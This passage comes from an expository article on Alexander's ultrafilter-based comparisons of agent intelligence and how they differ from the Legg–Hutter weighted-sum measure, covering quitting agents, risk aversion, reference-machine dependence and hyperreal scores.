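$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \Upsilon_{\text{even}}(\pi) + \Upsilon_{\text{odd}}(\pi),$$

where $\Upsilon_{\text{even}}$ is the weighted reward it can expect from interactions that open with an even observation, and $\Upsilon_{\text{odd}}$ is the rest. An environment with a random opening contributes to both parts. What the agent would do after an odd opening has no effect on $\Upsilon_{\text{even}}$, and vice versa.

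The argument needs two agents, $L$ and $H$, with $H$ scoring higher on both parts. Let $L$ always play "down", and let $H$ play "down" for $n$ turns and "up" from then on, where $n$ is large. For the even part, consider an environment that opens with an even observation, gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent plays "up", and gives no other rewards. It is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$. Since rewards are never negative and the weighted total is finite, we can choose $n$ so that rewards after turn $n$ contribute less than $w$ to $\Upsilon_{\text{even}}(L)$. $H$ gets the same rewards as $L$ up to that turn and gains at least $w$ afterward, so it scores higher. The odd part works in the same way, and a large enough $n$ works for both.

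Now choose the agents:

- $A$ acts as $L$ after an even opening and as $H$ after an odd one.
- $B$ acts as $H$ after an even opening and as $L$ after an odd one.
- $A'$ and $B'$ are both $L$.

$A$ and $B$ each score higher than $L$, because each uses the better plan on one part. But $A \oplus B$ follows $A$ after an even opening and $B$ after an odd one, so it always acts exactly as $L$ does. The team $A' \oplus B'$ also acts as $L$ does, so the two teams have equal scores. This answers Question 24. It also answers Question 23, which has a weaker assumption, and Question 25, because $\oplus$ is a special case of $\oplus_X$. The argument works for any reference machine, as long as there are at least two actions and both even and odd first observations are possible.

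The team with the better members can also score strictly lower. Legg and Hutter allow random agents, so an agent can mix the two plans and get any score between theirs. Let $d$ be the smaller of $H$'s two advantages over $L$. With suitable mixtures, the agents exceed $L$'s score on each part by the amounts in the table, in units of $d$. $A$ and $B$ each score $1.4d$ above $L$, and $A'$ and $B'$ each score only $0.5d$ above it, but the team of $A$ and $B$ scores $0.8d$ above $L$ and the team of $A'$ and $B'$ scores $1.0d$ above it.

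### Agents that stop when they have enough

The other theorems are about agents that quit. Alexander calls the action 0 "skip". An environment respects skipping if it always gives a reward of 0 in response to a skip. For an agent $A$ and a real number $r$, the quitting version $A{\upharpoonright}_r$ acts like $A$ while its total reward so far is below $r$. Once the total reaches or exceeds $r$, it skips forever. An environment has bounded rewards if no single reward is larger than 1, although punishments can be of any size. An electorate respects skipping or has bounded rewards if all its environments do.

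**Proposition 20.** Let $E$ respect skipping and have bounded rewards, and suppose $A >_E B$. If $B{\upharpoonright}_r =_E B$, then $A{\upharpoonright}_{r+1} >_E B$.

In other words, if $B$ loses nothing by stopping at $r$, then $A$ can stop at $r + 1$ and still beat $B$. The extra 1 allows for $B$ overshooting $r$. Suppose that $r = 10$ and that a final reward of 1 takes $B$ from 9.9 to 10.9. If $A$ would eventually earn 12, it loses by stopping at exactly 10 but wins by waiting until it has at least 11.

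The proof uses the environments where $B$ and $B{\upharpoonright}_r$ earn the same total and $A$ outperforms $B$. Each condition holds on a winning set, so both hold together on a winning set. In any such environment, $B{\upharpoonright}_r$ has less than $r$ before the reward that makes it stop. That reward is at most 1 and all later ones are 0, so $B{\upharpoonright}_r$ and $B$ both earn less than $r + 1$ in total. If $A$'s running total never reaches $r + 1$, then $A{\upharpoonright}_{r+1}$ acts exactly like $A$ and outperforms $B$. If it does reach $r + 1$, then $A{\upharpoonright}_{r+1}$ stops with at least $r + 1$, which is more than $B$ earns.

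Alexander states the proposition for every real number $r$, both in the paper and in the copy he deposited on PhilArchive, but it is true in general only when $r$ is above 0. Suppose that every environment opens with a reward of 0, gives 1 for the first action other than a skip, and gives nothing after that. $B$ always skips and earns 0, while $A$ acts at once and earns 1. Take $r = -1$. $B{\upharpoonright}_{-1}$ is the same as $B$, so all the assumptions hold. But $A{\upharpoonright}_0$ starts skipping once its total reaches 0, so it skips from the start and only ties with $B$.

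The proof wrongly assumes that the agent's total is below $r$ before the last reward it collects. The total before any reward is 0, which is below $r$ only if $r$ is positive. If the opening reward is 1 instead of 0, the same example refutes the proposition for every $r \le 0$. Requiring $r$ to be positive is a small correction, since a theorem about when to stop matters little for an agent whose target is 0 or less.

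**Question 26** asks whether Proposition 20 holds for the Legg–Hutter measure when the sum includes only environments that respect skipping and have bounded rewards. The answer depends on $r$. If $r$ is 0 or more, the answer is trivially yes, because Legg and Hutter cap total reward at 1, so $A{\upharpoonright}_{r+1}$ stops only when no reward is left and scores the same as $A$. If $r = -1$, the answer is no, because when $B$ always skips and $A$ is any agent with a higher score, $A{\upharpoonright}_0$ skips from the start and ties with $B$.

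**Questions 27 and 28** extend the same four questions to other measures. Question 27 covers several that José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed in 2010, and Question 28 covers one that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2011 for agents that compete in a sequence-prediction game. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), which Alexander wrote with Hibbard, describes the idea as judging an agent by the competitors it defeats, specifically by how fast their running times grow. Hibbard's measure isn't a weighted sum of rewards, so the argument about even and odd openings doesn't carry over directly.

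### Punishments and aversion to risk

Alexander calls an environment "merciful" if it never gives a negative reward.

**Proposition 22.** If $E$ is merciful and respects skipping, then $A{\upharpoonright}_r$ never ranks above $A$, for any agent $A$ and any real number $r$.

The two agents earn the same rewards until $A{\upharpoonright}_r$ stops. After that, $A{\upharpoonright}_r$ earns nothing, and $A$'s total reward can't decrease. The set of environments where $A{\upharpoonright}_r$ outperforms $A$ is therefore empty, and the empty set is never a winning set.

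The theorem is almost obvious, but Alexander learned something from seeing where its proof assumes that environments are merciful. If environments can give negative rewards, an agent may do better by quitting. Alexander and Hutter later made the same point with slot machines. A player should never walk away from a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should walk away at once from one that always pays between −1 and 0.

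With either machine, it is clear what the agent should do. The choice is harder when the agent can't tell in advance whether continuing will help. Suppose that every environment opens with a reward of 0 and gives a reward of 1 for the first action other than a skip. The second such action gives −3 in the even-numbered environments and 1 in the odd-numbered ones, and later actions have no effect. An agent $A$ that never skips ends with a total of −2 in the even-numbered environments and 2 in the odd-numbered ones, while $A{\upharpoonright}_1$ always ends with 1. So $A{\upharpoonright}_1$ ranks higher than $A$ if the even numbers are a winning set, and lower if the odd numbers are.

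Alexander concludes that when punishments exist, the ranking of agents ought to depend on how risk-averse we are. Someone who wants a safe total of at least 1 should prefer $A{\upharpoonright}_1$, and someone who wants the highest possible totals may prefer $A$. He expects risk aversion to be one of many hidden parameters of intelligence that the choice of ultrafilter might cover.

The lesson about risk seems right, but the ultrafilter is a poor way to express it. In the example, it can only make either the dangerous environments or the safe ones decisive, so raising the penalty from 3 to 3 million would change nothing, though a cautious person would care about the difference. Making the dangerous environments rarer might not change the result either, since a tiny share of the environments can be decisive. A weighted sum extended to negative rewards would reflect both changes, but it allows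 only one attitude to risk, because a loss always cancels a gain of the same size and weight.

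## How the comparison differs from the Legg–Hutter weighted sum

Alexander's comparator and the Legg–Hutter sum both start from the total reward each agent earns in each environment, but they use these totals differently.

### The size of a win

In voting theory terms, Alexander's environments cast ordinal votes, which rank the agents without showing how much better one is than another. The Legg–Hutter sum uses cardinal votes, which also show the size of the difference. Alexander accepts that in his system a lead of 10,000 in one environment helps an agent no more than a lead of 0.00001. He compares this to Elo ratings, which depend on wins, draws and losses but not on how decisive each win was.

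Alexander defends the comparator by arguing that the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. Every environment has an otherwise identical counterpart with rewards 10,000 times as large, and another with rewards 0.00001 times as large. If we rescale each environment by its own positive factor and the agents act as before, the comparator's rankings stay the same, but the ranking from a weighted sum can change. Suppose two environments have weights $\frac12$ and $\frac14$, and that $A$ leads by 0.2 in the first and $B$ by 0.3 in the second. $A$'s weighted lead is 0.1 and $B$'s is 0.075, so $A$ ranks higher. If we halve the rewards in the first environment and keep the weights, $A$'s weighted lead falls to 0.05 and $B$ ranks higher.

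The condition that agents act as before matters because agents see their rewards and could react to the change of scale. Legg and Hutter answer half of the objection by capping the total reward in every environment at 1. A lead of 10,000 is then impossible, and no environment can swamp the others just by giving larger rewards. But the cap sets no minimum, so an environment where the best possible total is 0.00001 also satisfies it, and a complete victory there adds almost nothing to an agent's score.

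Ignoring the size of a lead also loses useful information, because leads within a single environment are on the same scale. If $A$ earns 1, $B$ earns 0.5 and $C$ earns 0.49999 in one environment, $A$ has beaten $C$ far more convincingly than $B$ has, but the comparator treats the two wins alike.

### Which environments count

The Legg–Hutter weights have a finite sum, so some finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the total weight. Under a free ultrafilter, changing the votes of finitely many environments never changes the outcome of the comparison.

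Suppose an infinite list of distinct environments has weights $\frac12, \frac14, \frac18$ and so on. In each of the first 100 environments, agent $A$ earns 1 and agent $B$ earns 0. In all the rest, $A$ earns 0 and $B$ earns 0.01. The weighted sum is $1 - 2^{-100}$ for $A$ and only $0.01 \times 2^{-100}$ for $B$, so it ranks $A$ far higher. Every free ultrafilter ranks $B$ higher, because $B$ earns more in all but finitely many environments.

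The ultrafilter's ranking seems wrong if we care only about the first 100 environments. But the weighted sum can give early environments too much weight. If $A$ wins only the first environment, by 1, and $B$ wins all the others by 0.99, $A$ still scores higher, 0.5 to 0.495.

We can think of an ultrafilter as assigning weight 1 to each winning set of environments and weight 0 to each losing set. These weights add up correctly when we combine finitely many separate sets, but not infinitely many. Under a free ultrafilter, each environment has weight 0, yet all of them together have weight 1. Ordinary weights can't do this, so they must concentrate on a finite part of the list.

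Alexander objects that this concentration biases the Legg–Hutter measure towards agents that do well in simple environments. He says that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. The figure of 100 is questionable, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight but nearly doubles the number of possible environments, so the combined weight of the complex ones falls slowly. The objection still holds for some larger cutoff, which depends on the reference machine.

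### Choosing a machine or an ultrafilter

Changing the reference machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of machine can matter, using a version of the measure with discounted rewards and scores between 0 and 1.

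Suppose an agent's first action in some environment leads either to "heaven", with reward 1 forever, or to "hell", with reward 0 forever. The Legg–Hutter weights can be chosen so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. Every deterministic agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and its first action alone determines which.

The same trick works against AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. But if we change the measure so that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to maximum reward forever, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come as close as we like to the top score under some choice of machine. Their proof puts a large weight on an environment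 that gives zero reward forever after any departure from that agent's behaviour.

Another of their theorems implies that the choice of machine can determine the result of almost any comparison. Suppose two agents act differently after the same history. One environment can lead both agents to that point and then reward only the first agent's action, while another can reward only the second agent's. Each agent therefore does better than the other in one of these environments, and can score higher overall under a machine that gives that environment nearly all the weight.

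If the electorate contains every computable environment, the choice of free ultrafilter can also determine which of two agents ranks higher, provided they act differently at some point. Infinitely many environments reward only the first agent's action at that point, since environments can differ in what they show afterwards, and infinitely many reward only the second agent's. Any infinite set of environments is a winning set under some free ultrafilter, so either agent can rank higher.

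Alexander argues that when a definition can't avoid arbitrary choices, it should leave them as an explicit parameter, as his does with the ultrafilter. He gives future discounting as one example, which he says involves infinitely many arbitrary decisions with no known connection to intelligence.

This is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't clearly favour ultrafilters. The reference machine is also a parameter, and Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on it could be useful. To measure skill at chess, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments are easiest to program. The weighted sum does require weights to halve with each extra bit, a choice the comparator leaves open.

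People can write down a reference machine and argue about whether it is natural. This is a practical advantage over a free ultrafilter, which nobody can inspect in this way. Leike and Hutter, for example, consider requiring that a proposed machine and a standard one can each simulate the other with a short program, but they concede that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

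### Scores and hyperreal values

An electorate defines a value for each agent, even though Alexander set out to compare agents without giving them numbers. The value is the list of the agent's totals in environments $e_0, e_1, e_2, \dots$. Two lists count as equal if they agree on a winning set of positions, and one is larger than another if it is larger on a winning set. With a free ultrafilter, these lists form the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. $A$ ranks above $B$ exactly when $A$'s hyperreal value is larger.

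In the example with 100 environments, $A$'s list is 100 ones followed by zeros, which equals 0 because the first 100 positions don't matter. $B$'s list is 100 zeros followed by 0.01 forever, which equals 0.01. If $B$ instead earned $\frac1{101}, \frac1{102}, \frac1{103}$ and so on in the later environments, it would still rank above $A$, because its value would be an infinitesimal, a number above 0 but below every positive real number.

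Infinitesimals can also separate agents that are equal under the Legg–Hutter measure. Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes a "Garden of Eden" environment that gives a reward of 1 at the start and takes it away the first time the agent performs a forbidden action. If an agent performs this action with probability $q$ on every turn, its expected total after $n$ turns is $(1-q)^n$. After ten turns, this total is about 0.90 for $q = 0.01$ and $10^{-20}$ for $q = 0.99$, but it approaches 0 as $n$ grows for any $q$ above 0.

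Alexander and Pedersen turned this into a result about intelligence scores by constructing a reference machine on which the garden has a complexity of 1 bit and its sign-flipped twin, which swaps rewards and punishments, has a complexity of 2 bits. Every other environment has the same complexity as its own twin. These agents ignore their rewards, so their results in all the other pairs cancel. That leaves $(\frac12 - \frac14)$ times their expected total in the garden, which is 0 for every such agent with $q$ above 0, so those agents score 0.

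Alexander and Pedersen solve this by listing an agent's weighted score after each turn and treating the list as a hyperreal number. Here the score after $n$ turns is $\frac14(1-q)^n$, so a smaller $q$ gives a larger value under every free ultrafilter. The new score differs from the old one by at most an infinitesimal if the sum includes only environments whose expected running totals stay between −1 and 1. In this system the voters are numbers of turns, and the environments keep their Legg–Hutter weights.

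They acknowledge that the machine is contrived, but conjecture that more familiar machines have similar problems that are harder to find. Discounting later rewards would also separate the agents, but it would impose the limited planning horizon that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. The example shows that a hyperreal score can keep useful information even when environments don't vote.

### What has been proved about weighted sums

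In 2019, Alexander doubted that anyone would prove interesting, non-contrived structural theorems about the Legg–Hutter measure. He thought any such theorem would either depend on specific choices in the definition, which seemed unlikely, or be so general that it was weak. He later co-authored several theorems that tested this prediction.

For any agent, Alexander and Hutter define a reversed agent that confuses rewards with punishments. It acts as the original would if every reward it had received had the opposite sign. They prove that with a suitable reference machine, the reversed agent's score is exactly minus the original's. To build such a machine from any other, they require every program to begin with one of two keywords, one of which flips the sign of all rewards. Each environment then has the same complexity as the environment that differs only in the sign of its rewards. The theorem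 depends on the choice of machine, but the choice has a clear purpose, which is to remove a bias between rewards and punishments.

Alexander and Hutter also state a version for comparisons: if $A$ ranks above $B$, then reversed $A$ should rank below reversed $B$. Ultrafilter comparators can violate this. For example, suppose half the environments in an electorate start with a reward of $\frac12$, then give a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is "press" and 0 otherwise. The other half are the same environments with the sign of every reward flipped. The environments can show different observations so that they are all distinct. $A$ presses only if the first reward is positive, and $B$ never presses.

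If the original environments win, $A$ ranks above $B$. Reversed $A$ treats the positive opening as negative and doesn't press, so it ties with $B$, which is its own reverse. If the twins win, an agent that presses only after a negative opening ranks below $B$, but its reverse also ties with $B$. The symmetry fails whichever half wins. A weighted sum that gives each environment the same weight as its twin preserves the symmetry because it counts both halves.

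The 2023 theorem about mixtures is more general because it holds for any weights on the environments. A mixture is a team that picks a member at random and scores the weighted average of its members' scores. Alexander and colleagues used the theorem to show that an agent that scores strictly higher than every slightly different agent must be deterministic in every situation it can reach. If it chose between two actions at random, we could shift a little probability towards either one. The original's score would be the average of the two altered agents' scores, so it couldn't be higher than both.

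This result seems useful despite its generality, so Alexander's prediction was too pessimistic. The mixture theorem also holds for ultrafilters if we allow random agents and compare their expected totals. A mixture's hyperreal value is then the weighted average of its members' values.

### Moving agents between versions of reinforcement learning

In some versions of reinforcement learning the environment moves first, as in the 2019 paper, and in others the agent does. Alexander and Pedersen imagine a lab that publishes agents for one version and a factory that converts them for another. If the lab publishes a better agent, will the converted agent also be better?

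The preservation theorem gives a condition under which, for any ultrafilter the factory uses, the lab can choose one that makes their rankings agree. Each of the factory's environments must have its own counterpart in the lab's version, and any two of the lab's agents must finish in the same order in the counterpart as their converted versions do in the factory's environment. To get this ultrafilter, the lab first counts a set as winning if it contains the counterparts of all the environments in one of the factory's winning sets. A non-constructive step then extends this collection to a full ultrafilter.

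Suppose environments move first in the lab, but agents move first in the factory. The factory can convert a lab agent by giving it a fake opening message with reward 0 and observation 0. Each factory environment's counterpart in the lab is then the same environment with that opening added. Converting a factory agent for the lab is harder. Dropping the environment's opening message could be disastrous if it contains the key to all later, encrypted messages, so Alexander and Pedersen instead withhold the most recent message at each turn. The agent then receives everything one turn late.

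The drawback of the fake opening is that environments beginning with it form a winning set in the lab's ultrafilter, so environments with any other opening don't affect the comparison. An impossibility theorem in the December 2021 draft suggests this is unavoidable. Take an agent $P$ and a twisted version that acts like $P$ after the fake opening but like reversed $P$ after any other. If $P$ is good, it should rank above its twisted version. After conversion the two are identical, because both receive only the fake opening. Therefore, no method of comparison can both rank $P$ higher and preserve all rankings under this conversion.

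The draft presents this as evidence that the odd features of ultrafilter comparators are hard to avoid. But the theorem seems to reveal more about the conversion, which turns two different agents into one, than about the comparators. The current version of the paper omits it.

A weighted sum works equally well in this example, though Alexander and Pedersen weren't sure that weighted sums were tractable enough for guarantees of this kind. The lab can give each counterpart the weight of the factory's original environment and give every other environment weight 0. Each agent then has the same score before and after conversion. Legg and Hutter's weights wouldn't work because they are never 0.

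The current version also covers four forms of reinforcement learning, one for each combination of deterministic or random agents with deterministic or random environments. There are 12 ways to move agents from one form to another, and Alexander and Pedersen found that only five allow a suitable translation when rewards are whole numbers. These are the moves that start from deterministic agents and random environments, or that end with random agents and deterministic environments.

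These moves work because deterministic agents and environments are special cases of random ones. Agents go from the old version to the new, while the new version's environments need counterparts in the old. In these five cases, neither step has to remove randomness. The five do not include a move in either direction between the fully deterministic setting of the 2019 paper and a fully random one like Legg and Hutter's.

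### Current use

Researchers still use the weighted sum as a reference point, as in *From AGI to ASI*, while Alexander describes his own comparators as "purely theoretical". However, Alexander and Hutter cite Bill Hibbard and José Hernández-Orallo among those who have criticised the sum as subjective because of its reference machine. Anyone who uses it must also accept that simple environments deserve more weight, and that rewards from different environments share a scale on which it makes sense to add them.
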